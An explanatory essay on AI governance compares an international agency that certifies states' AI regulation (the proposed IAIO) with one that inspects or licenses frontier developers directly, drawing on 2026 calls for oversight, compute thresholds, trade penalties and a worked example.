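# Certifying states or certifying AI developers: two designs for an international AI agency

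## The choice: whom would an international AI agency examine?

An international AI agency would let governments jointly oversee the most capable AI systems. None exists yet. Advocates usually point to an existing agency in another industry as a model, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes common rules for air travel. They agree less about whom the new agency should examine.

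Under some proposals, the agency would examine states. Its auditors would read a country's AI laws, test how well the domestic regulator (the national authority that oversees developers) applies them, and then certify the country. This is called jurisdictional certification, and its best-known version is the International AI Organization (IAIO), which Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023. Under other proposals, the agency would deal directly with frontier developers, the few companies and laboratories that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under direct inspection, the agency's own staff examine a developer, its models or its data centres. Under direct licensing, a developer needs the agency's permission to train or release a model.

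### Treaties bind states, and companies build the models

International agencies normally get their powers from treaties between states. Companies are not parties to these treaties, and in many countries a treaty places no duty on them until the government passes a law to carry it out. This mattered less for most of the twentieth century's dangerous technologies, because governments owned or paid for much of the equipment, but private firms develop most frontier AI. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in November 2026 that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". He added that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were poorly equipped for the change.

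An agency can reach a developer through a state that has power over the developer. The home state, where the developer has its headquarters or legal seat, can pass a law requiring it to admit inspectors or apply for a licence. A host state, meaning any other country where the developer trains, runs or sells its models, can set conditions for doing business there. Some international bodies deal with companies directly, but they still depend on states. The European Commission can fine a company, but only because the EU's member states gave it that power by treaty. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, signs exploration contracts with companies, but a private company can apply only if a member state sponsors it.

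The alternative is to ask the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, an initiative of President Emmanuel Macron, and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call has no means of enforcement. The same is true of most arrangements of this kind, because a firm that consents can usually withdraw when its promise becomes expensive to keep, and a rival that never signed isn't bound at all. Governments still seem to accept that they need the firms. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, the signatories hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

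### Six terms that are easy to confuse

Certifying, licensing and inspecting differ in what the examiner looks at and in what happens to someone who fails, but politicians and commentators often use the terms as if they meant roughly the same thing.

| Term | Meaning | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A written requirement against which someone can check a product, a person or an organisation | ISO 668 fixes the outer dimensions of freight containers |
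| Audit | A systematic check of records, procedures and practice against a standard | An accounting firm goes through a company's yearly accounts |
| Inspection | A first-hand look at a site or an object | A food inspector opens the refrigerators in a restaurant kitchen |
| Certificate | A document in which an examiner attests that the holder met a standard | A certifier attests that a farm grows its wheat organically |
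| Licence | Legal permission, without which an activity is unlawful | A doctor may not treat patients without one |
| Accreditation | A finding that an examiner is competent to examine others | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses laboratories that test drinking water |

A farmer without an organic certificate can still sell wheat, just not as organic, whereas a doctor who practises without a licence commits an offence. But a certificate can be almost as binding as a licence if governments attach a consequence to it. For example, they might let only certified states, or firms from those states, trade in AI products or the chips that AI needs. This is called conditional market access.

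Jurisdictional certification is also closer to accreditation than its name suggests, because the agency judges the domestic regulator, which judges the companies. The agency's own staff may therefore never examine whether a given model is safe.

### Four questions for sorting the designs

Any proposal for an agency, however loosely worded, has to answer four questions sooner or later:

1. Whom do the rules legally bind?
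2. Whom, or what, do the examiners examine?
3. Who grants or withholds permission?
4. Who punishes a breach?

The four questions rarely have the same answer in existing arrangements, so an agency "for companies" might examine companies without also binding, licensing and fining them. In the case of a Japanese power reactor, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the Japanese state not to make nuclear weapons, while the IAEA's inspectors examine the reactor site, which belongs to an electricity company. Japan's own Nuclear Regulation Authority gives permission to run the reactor; the IAEA licenses nobody. If Japan diverted nuclear material to weapons, the IAEA's board could report it to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions on the country. A politician who calls for "an IAEA for AI" is therefore asking for international inspection of facilities, but not for international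 licences.

### Where the debate stood in late 2026

Within about two months in the autumn of 2026, heads of government, a leading scientist, the chief executives of two frontier developers and the UN Secretary-General called for some form of international oversight. They were fairly specific about testing and incident reports but said much less about permission and punishment.

The broadest group of governments backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. The Finnish list has leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. By the next day, when the Dutch government released the statement, the count had reached 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory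 testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

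The wording is compatible with either design. It doesn't specify what would be verified, which might be that a state enforces its laws, that a developer follows its safety protocol, or that a model lacks some dangerous ability. The body could also enable verification without doing it, so an institution that published test methods and left the testing to domestic regulators would fit the wording as well as one with its own inspectors. Stanciuc's paraphrase, that the body would "verify compliance", is firmer than the original. The thresholds concern the capabilities of models, which suggests that somebody must measure models, but the leaders do not say who. They also address the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a public authority can make an unwilling firm test, and they do not mention licences.

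The absent states matter at least as much as the signatories. Stanciuc notes that, as of 22 September, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had nevertheless said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The best-known frontier developers are based in China or in the United States, whose government has rejected international oversight of AI. As host states for those developers, the signatories can set terms for access to their own markets, but they cannot make a laboratory in California or Hangzhou admit an inspector.

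On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made the clearest demand for licences. He argued in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, that it is safe to deploy. He wants frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, with compulsory liability insurance and a duty to report security incidents.

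On the second question, Bengio would have examiners assess the developer's system before training as well as before release. He does not say who would issue the licence. His three comparisons suggest domestic regulators. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The EU handles some of this work at Union level, but no worldwide body licenses drugs, airliners or power plants. Other parts of the speech suggest a more international arrangement. Bengio objects that a small group in a handful of countries now makes the decisions, and holds that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". A licence from the developer's home state would leave that objection largely unanswered. An international licensing authority could address it, as could an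 international audit of the national ones, and the speech is compatible with both.

The executives who spoke at the same meeting put more weight on shared methods. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support; systems of evaluation and verification with which states could assess frontier capabilities and check commitments; and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, along with notification of incidents that matter for global security. His example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Such a ban could bind states without any examiner. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, which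 many arms-control specialists regard as its main weakness. Amodei's second proposal would add verification, to be carried out by states. It is not clear from Xinhua's account whether they would check each other's commitments or those of companies.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies should not build a system unless they can give strong evidence that it can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This is close to Bengio's test, but without the independent experts or the licence. Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. He was less specific about who should have authority, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments must shape them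 (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). In these press accounts, neither Altman nor Amodei says who would issue licences, but the accounts may have omitted it.

Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, suggested a different approach after a cyberattack on his company in July involved an autonomous AI agent. He called for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what such an agent did. If the traces were public, outside researchers could do part of an inspector's work. However, they would see the traces only after the event, and his proposal has no stage at which anyone could refuse permission.

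Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to put independent, credible oversight in place. UN News quotes a more modest call to "begin discussions" on the framework. The two are compatible, but a year is short for a negotiation that has not started, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His outline has six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", and help for countries that lack the means to carry these out.

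Here the evaluators would examine the model, which sounds like direct inspection, but Guterres does not say whether they would work for an international body, a domestic regulator or a private firm, and none of the six parts is a licence. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that accountability must also reach the companies, as it reached the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Bengio chose the same three industries, and they leave the same gap, because it is mostly national authorities that hold those makers to account.

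The most concrete ideas about punishment at Bridgetown came from two politicians speaking for host states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants a "kill switch" with which her government could cut off access to a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. Neither politician's idea needs the consent of the developer's home state, which is much of the appeal. But the strength of the threat depends on the size of the market. A developer would hardly notice losing Barbados but would be hurt by losing France, and perhaps the rest of the EU with it. Macron's condition also requires someone to judge whether companies keep to the principles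 after accepting them, and the UN News report of his message doesn't say who that would be.

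## How certifying states would work

Macron wants a company's access to markets to depend on what it has promised. Three years earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that access depend on a certificate that the company's country must earn. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would issue the certificate, and other governments would refuse to trade with countries that fail to earn it. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and policy institutes.

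### From minimum standards to a certificate

The authors assume that countries with leading AI industries will regulate developers at home, through licences and liability for harm. The rest of the plan follows in six steps:

1. Leading regulators help other governments to set up similar agencies, exchange technical experts with them and decide which technical information they can share.
2. A group of like-minded states founds the IAIO, which works with domestic regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves.
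3. A state that wants a certificate writes the standards into its own law.
4. The IAIO audits the state, looking both at the law and at the regulator's capacity to enforce it.
5. If the state passes on both counts, the IAIO certifies it.
6. Other states admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain has a certificate. They may also stop selling AI chips to countries without one.

The standards set a minimum. A country could add stricter rules and choose its own legal means of meeting the minimum. According to the proposal, governments are unlikely to agree on privacy, where the EU, the United States and China already differ, but they could agree on threats to public safety, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

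The audit is the difficult step. Auditors can check technical compliance, which means having the required rules on the books, by comparing a law with the standard clause by clause. Effectiveness, which means making the rules work, is harder for an outsider to see. The proposal borrows here from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering that assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. The proposal has no similar list for AI, but a plausible item would be whether the regulator notices when somebody starts a large training run without permission. The IAIO might also keep a register of AI chips and their owners, which would let auditors compare the chips in a country with those its regulator knows about.

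### Three licences, and thresholds from 2023

Under one detailed proposal for the standards, a certified state would run three licensing schemes, all under its own law and through its own regulator.

| Licence for | Example threshold (2023) | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Advance notice of the training method, data and hardware; an evaluation of the model's risks by the firm or a third party; after release, limits on access and safeguards against copying |
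| A firm | No figure | Secure systems, adherence to guidance on sharing models, a record of past compliance |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre-grade chips | No computing power for unlicensed firms or projects; an account of all chips bought; strong cybersecurity; reports on customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

An operation here is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator can still refuse permission.

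The data-centre licence helps enforce the other two. A developer that skips its own licence still needs thousands of chips, and a licensed operator is not allowed to rent them to it. The obvious way round this is to split the training among several small data centres that each stay under 1,000 chips. The proposal's suggested remedies are to count total computing capacity instead of chips, consider how close together the chips are, and rely on operators' reports to reveal a divided training run. It also calls for regulators to have the technical means to check that a project ran on the hardware the developer declared.

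The two figures were only examples, and both are now far behind the industry. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the example threshold. It also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the threshold had risen at that rate since 2023, it would now be about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

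Data centres have grown just as quickly. The largest site at the end of 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the site could have reached the example threshold in under two hours. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is just 7% of the capacity it gives for the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies the equivalent of about 1.2 million chips there. Epoch AI calculates that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

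A regulator that kept the old figures would have to license many models well short of the frontier. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations was still fairly selective. Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10²³ that year. Almost half had weights that anyone could download, and most of those would have needed no licence because they were trained with less than 10²⁴ operations. More models are now passing much higher thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act uses that threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

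Raising the threshold as the frontier advances could exempt models as capable as the ones for which the state introduced the licence. Developers find more efficient training methods every year, so a model with a given dangerous ability needs fewer operations than before. Trager and colleagues knew that the threshold would need adjusting for efficiency, and that this might require knowledge of methods that developers keep secret. They suggest that regulators estimate efficiency by comparing the computing a model used with its test scores, which would not reveal the methods. Even so, every certified state would have to write each new IAIO figure into its law before auditors could hold anyone to it, which is slow for a field where the largest data centre doubles in seven months.

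### Refusing to trade with uncertified states

The IAIO could not fine anyone or close a data centre, so the authors rely on conditional market access to give its certificates force.

The import rule covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, but it is unclear how far this reaches. The paper refers in one place to "relevant AI products", which might mean chatbots and other software built on a frontier model. In its summary of the regime, certified states require that any AI "involved in product development" comes from a certified country. Read literally, this would keep out a car if its engineers had written the brake software with an uncertified model. A customs officer couldn't tell this by inspecting the car, and the paper accepts that software is harder to control than physical goods. The narrow reading is much easier to administer, though it gives uncertified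 states less to fear.

The export rule covers inputs, chiefly chips. Buying them would require a certificate, but governments could still refuse a sale for other reasons. The proposal's models are existing export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members tell each other about sales they have refused so that a buyer cannot simply turn to another member. Chips suit export controls because so few firms make good ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China makes. Losing access to Nvidia would therefore hurt any country that wanted to train frontier models, but the United States would largely decide whether to cut a country off.

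Trager and colleagues argue that such bans are, on their face, compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, though they concede that lawyers disagree about whether those rules cover AI at all. The WTO's agreements on goods and services let a member restrict trade to protect life or health, if it does not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. A separate exception lets members take measures they consider necessary for their essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules that follow international standards, and the IAIO's standards could qualify.

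A ban that relies on the health exception may have to pass a "necessity test", in which a WTO panel considers:

- how important the protected interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
- how severely the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The paper argues confidently that the interest is important. It says that the measure's contribution and the lack of an alternative would depend on how governments designed the controls, but that controls in line with agreed standards would probably pass if they reduce the risks. The question of alternatives seems to me a bigger difficulty than the paper acknowledges, because it favours the rival design.

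A careful developer in an uncertified country could object that importers might test its model instead, which would protect them as well as a ban and restrict trade less. The IAIO's design does avoid a conflict with several regional trade agreements, which, as Tech Policy Press notes, forbid governments to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of market access. The IAIO's condition applies to the country, so nobody at the border has to ask the company for its code.

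### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

Trade bans hurt the countries that impose them, because their consumers lose products and their exporters lose customers. Every other country gets the added safety without bearing these losses, so each government would prefer that others do the punishing. This free-rider problem weakens most international sanctions.

The proposed remedy is to make the trade rules part of the standard. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states, from a strong one, in which a country must put the restrictions into domestic law before the IAIO will certify it. The full proposal treats the strong version as an option that would take effect after some lead time. The proposal's short summary, *Proposing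 an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), lists a commitment to ban imports from uncertified states among the standards, and a ban on exporting AI inputs as a possible addition.

Under the strong version, a government that quietly keeps trading with an uncertified country risks losing its own certificate and its access to every certified market. Punishment is the default, and governments could avoid it only by agreeing to change the rules. The difficulty of collective action therefore protects enforcement instead of undermining it. The paper says a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation, and it cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

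The same mechanism can also drive states out. Suppose certified states account for 60% of the world's trade in AI, and one that accounts for 25% leaves. The remaining members account for 35%, and to keep their certificates they must not trade with the other 65%. A member that cared mainly about trade would now do better outside, and its departure would make staying even less attractive for the next. The authors fear such a cascade if a key market leaves. They think the regime, "if it survived at all", might fall back to the basic version, in which members could keep their certificates and go on trading with the country that left.

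The authors discuss this as a danger for an established regime, but it is at least as serious at the start. They suggest beginning with a few major players. If the United States stayed out, as its rejection of international oversight suggests it would, founders who chose the strong version would have to ban models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few governments would accept that for a new certificate. A long lead time would postpone the problem. The basic version would avoid it but bring back the free riders.

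### Why the authors would certify states and not firms

Part of the case for certifying states is that it helps protect developers' secrets, because international officials learn less about how the best models work if domestic regulators deal with developers. The case also includes other reasons, some of which would hold even if developers had no secrets to protect.

A domestic regulator can act faster than the IAEA. It can suspend a licence under its own law as soon as it finds a violation, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. The paper identifies a further weakness in the IAEA comparison. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the most advanced states, which have the most to lose from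 inspection.

The authors also worry that a country might loosen its rules to attract developers or give its own firms an advantage, and that others might follow. Auditing each country's rules addresses this directly, whereas certifying a single firm would reveal little about what its government allows other firms to do.

Finally, the design needs relatively little new international law. Aviation, shipping and finance already have bodies that audit states, and Harack lists not needing a treaty among the advantages. Governments could found the IAIO informally and give its certificates force through domestic trade law. Countries would keep some freedom in how they regulate, and those too small to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms.

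Most of these arguments depend on competent domestic regulators in the countries that matter most. Trager and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect such regulators in large industrial states such as the United States and China. If a leading state has none, the IAIO can refuse the certificate, but it has no other way to influence the developers there.

### The limit to civilian AI

The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The authors also call military AI an urgent problem, but they would start with civilian AI because private firms were building most of the leading models, governments were already discussing how to regulate them, and arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They hope that methods for monitoring civilian AI will later prove useful for military agreements.

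The line between civilian and military AI depends on who builds a system and why, not on what it can do. A model that a company develops for the general public would count as civilian even if an army later bought access to it. But a government could take a project out of the IAIO's reach by bringing it under its own direct authority, and it would be most tempted to do so with the most capable models. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) expect advanced AI to have substantial civilian and military uses, and argue that technologies of this kind may need new forms of governance.

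### Who would sit on the board

The paper leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a public-private partnership. It argues that the UN is probably not the right home, because the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. Its example of a non-profit is ICANN, the private body that administers the internet's domain names. ICANN has kept the system working, but governments that want more influence over it often question its legitimacy. The paper's example of a partnership is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose governing bodies include governments, firms and charities.

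Whatever its form, the board would have to satisfy the countries with frontier developers, which might otherwise stay away, without shutting out everyone else. The authors describe three ways of giving some states more influence: votes weighted by, for example, economic output; permanent seats; and decision by consensus, which in practice favours the powerful. They are most interested in the method of the IAEA, whose board reserves places for the states currently most advanced in nuclear technology. In an AI version, membership would change as countries advanced or fell behind in AI. The authors would add technical experts, representatives of civil society and states without frontier developers.

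The proposal does not specify who would vote to withdraw a certificate. Withdrawing one could be the board's hardest decision, particularly if the country held a reserved seat.

### An example: one country applies twice

A hypothetical country of 15 million people has one frontier developer and a handful of large data centres. The developer sells its model mostly abroad. Several trading partners have joined the IAIO under the strong version, so the government applies for a certificate.

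Parliament passes a law with all three licences and the required trade bans, and sets up a regulator with 14 staff. The IAIO's auditors find that the law matches the standards. They then ask for the regulator's files and find that it licensed the developer's latest model in nine days, relying entirely on the developer's own evaluation, and that nobody on its staff could check which hardware the training had used. Two data-centre operators never submitted their chip accounts, and the regulator did not ask for them. The IAIO refuses to certify the country because it has achieved technical compliance but not effectiveness.

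Certified states now bar the developer's model and other companies' products that contain it, and chip suppliers in those states withhold the developer's next order. These restrictions apply even if the model is one of the safest on the market. They give the developer, which might otherwise have lobbied for a weak regulator, a reason to lobby for a strong one. Exporters who use the model have the same reason, and the whole design relies on this pressure.

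The government triples the regulator's budget. The regulator still has trouble hiring, since most people in the country who understand frontier models work for the developer, at salaries the state can't match. The IAIO lends it experts, as proposed in the paper, and partner countries train its staff. The regulator begins commissioning outside evaluations and compares the developer's training records with the data centre's. In the second year, it discovers that an operator has rented 3,000 chips to an unlicensed customer. It fines the operator and suspends its licence.

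When the country reapplies, the auditors have a real case to examine. They certify the country, and the developer gets its markets back. The country must also enforce the trade bans against uncertified states, which will be expensive if its hospitals or banks use a model from one of them. The auditors have still not tested the developer's model, so they will not catch the mistake if the regulator has misjudged the model's risks despite having good staff and sound procedures.

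The proposal leaves open some practical questions that would matter greatly to this country. It sets no waiting period before a second application and no procedure for an appeal. It also does not specify whether customers abroad could keep using a model they bought before the refusal, or whether a country that was nearly ready could get a provisional certificate.

### What the authors and others have changed since 2023

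The 2023 plan was for a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the IAIO's structure within six months. Governments met for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, but they founded no such organisation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research programme that Trager directs, has since described the plan in *International AI Governance* as only "a potential approach" to harmonising civilian rules.

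Trager's first addition addressed training runs that developers split among data centres. Domestic operators' reports can reveal such a run if the data centres are all in one country, but not if they are in several. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, he called for an international reporting regime for developers and computing providers, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) records. He acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality, and proposed that providers report only metadata where possible. States might also need exceptions for national security, which could be used to hide training runs. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, which the Initiative published later that year, also identifies oversight of computing providers as an area that would benefit strongly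 from international rules, while stressing that not every AI issue needs them.

A meeting of experts on a planned British law produced a softer alternative to the IAIO. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-wrote, suggests that regulators give each other assurances about the safety of the developers they oversee. Britain would rely on a foreign regulator's assurances when they were credible, but keep the power to act directly in an emergency against companies whose systems could cause it "substantial and foreseeable" harm. This needs no central certifier or automatic trade ban, so a few countries could start it without much risk. However, each government would have to decide for itself whom to trust, and could go easy on an ally. The British law has been slow to come. In September 2026,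 *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support a lawmaker's bill to ban superintelligence, although it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

The Initiative later studied how states could tell whether others were keeping to an AI agreement, a problem the 2023 paper had largely left to the auditors. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, examines this problem under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

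Other proposals keep the trade penalty but attach it to something else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states, alongside an international agency for safeguards and monitoring. This keeps the export restrictions of conditional market access but drops the import ban, which is harder to police. An article from the United Nations University would make transparency a requirement for market access, which would place a condition on the developer as well as on its government.

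Nobody has yet audited states in the way the IAIO would, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes close to a first draft of such an audit. It grades AI governance in tiers from S to D. For rules on AI agents, policy arrangements alone earn a B, while the two highest tiers also require regulatory action. This is roughly the difference between technical compliance and effectiveness. Other indicators cover cross-border cooperation, including whether a country's market-access arrangements extend to foreign AI services. The data for those indicators come from public searches, which can turn up a law or a published fine but would not have uncovered the missing chip accounts in the example above.

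## How inspecting or licensing developers directly would work

In a direct design, the agency sends its own staff to the developer or its data centres, whereas an IAIO auditor could certify a country without examining a model. Inspectors only report what they find and leave someone else to decide what happens to the developer, while a licensing authority makes that decision itself.

The difference between inspection and licensing is easiest to see when the agency is short of staff. Developers can carry on without being inspected, so some training runs go unexamined, but they have to wait for a licence. A licensing agency also takes on more of the blame if a model causes a disaster, because the developer can point to the licence.

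People who call for an agency often don't distinguish between inspecting developers and licensing them. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two of his co-founders called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a model. The first three powers are inspection. The fourth goes beyond the IAEA's powers and comes close to licensing, since a body that can restrict a release can presumably forbid it, although developers would still not need permission to start training. Altman and his colleagues also wanted to spare smaller models "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which suggests that they expected licences for larger ones. They did not say who would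 make the decisions or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

### What brings a developer under the rules

Every direct scheme needs a trigger, a fact about a model or a company that makes the rules apply. Most proposals use the computing power used in training, as the IAIO's example thresholds do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they argue that nobody can predict this with confidence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

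Another possible trigger for review is a model's release. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory US review of frontier models before public release. This gives examiners a finished model to test, but it comes too late if thieves copy the model during training or if the developer is already using it internally.

Rules might also apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain level, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests. Because this threshold would cover the whole company, a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting its work into several smaller training runs. Inspectors would also have a fairly stable list of firms to visit. But the rules would not cover a small firm with an unusually efficient method.

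Whichever trigger governments choose, the agency has to find out when a developer has reached it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the computing thresholds in existing rules rest on figures that developers report themselves. Software has recognised AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide a run. Chips that count their own operations might be harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become common enough to rely on. Until then, an agency that doubts a developer's figures will usually have to send inspectors.

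### Five proposals side by side

Two more proposals come from academic researchers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, including Trager and Bengio, describes four possible bodies. The one closest to an inspectorate, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards for models that pose global threats, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge makes a more specific proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which describes an International AI Agency that would develop in five phases.

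The fifth proposal in the table is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

| Proposal | Trigger | What examiners look at | Who gives permission | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power | Systems, security and compliance with safety standards | Not specified, though the authority could restrict deployment | Not specified |
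| Ho and colleagues | Global threats from advanced models | Possibly, compliance with a future set of rules | Not the new organisation | Left to the future rules |
| Belfield | A training run above a threshold that was about 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and would rise | Company documents and chip use, later data centres | The domestic regulator | The state can lose access to advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² operations for permission, 10²⁴ for a ban | Training code, data, chips and partly trained models | American and Chinese inspectors | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
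| ControlAI | 10²⁵ operations for a model, 10¹⁷ operations a second for a data centre | Plans for reducing risk, shutdown procedures, records of chips and customers | The national regulator | Loss of licences, deletion of the model, prosecution |

The table leaves out whom the rules would legally bind, because inspecting or licensing developers directly changes this less than the word "directly" suggests. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty in which each state promises to stop the companies on its territory from breaking the limits. ControlAI would bind companies, but through national law. International inspectors would deal with developers under some of these plans, but each developer would still answer to a government.

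### Plans that leave the licence at home

In the first three phases of Belfield's plan, national AI safety institutes test new models, exchange results and turn their methods into common standards, while governments settle the larger questions at AI summits. Monitoring begins in the fourth phase, when the agency's staff would compare what companies publish with what they promised and with the findings of independent auditors. They would also try cryptographic checks, which can show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Inspectors enter data centres only in the fifth phase, as a trial, and might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring.

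The agency would not license anything in any of the five phases. Belfield thinks frontier training runs may one day need advance approval, as rocket launches do, but domestic regulators would give it. The penalty would also fall on states, because the plan's Secure Chips Agreement would cut off any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. This is very close to the IAIO. Belfield says the IAIO monitors jurisdictions while the new agency would monitor "projects", meaning firms and facilities, but also describes the difference as a spectrum. By the four sorting questions, the plan combines international inspection with national licences and a penalty for states.

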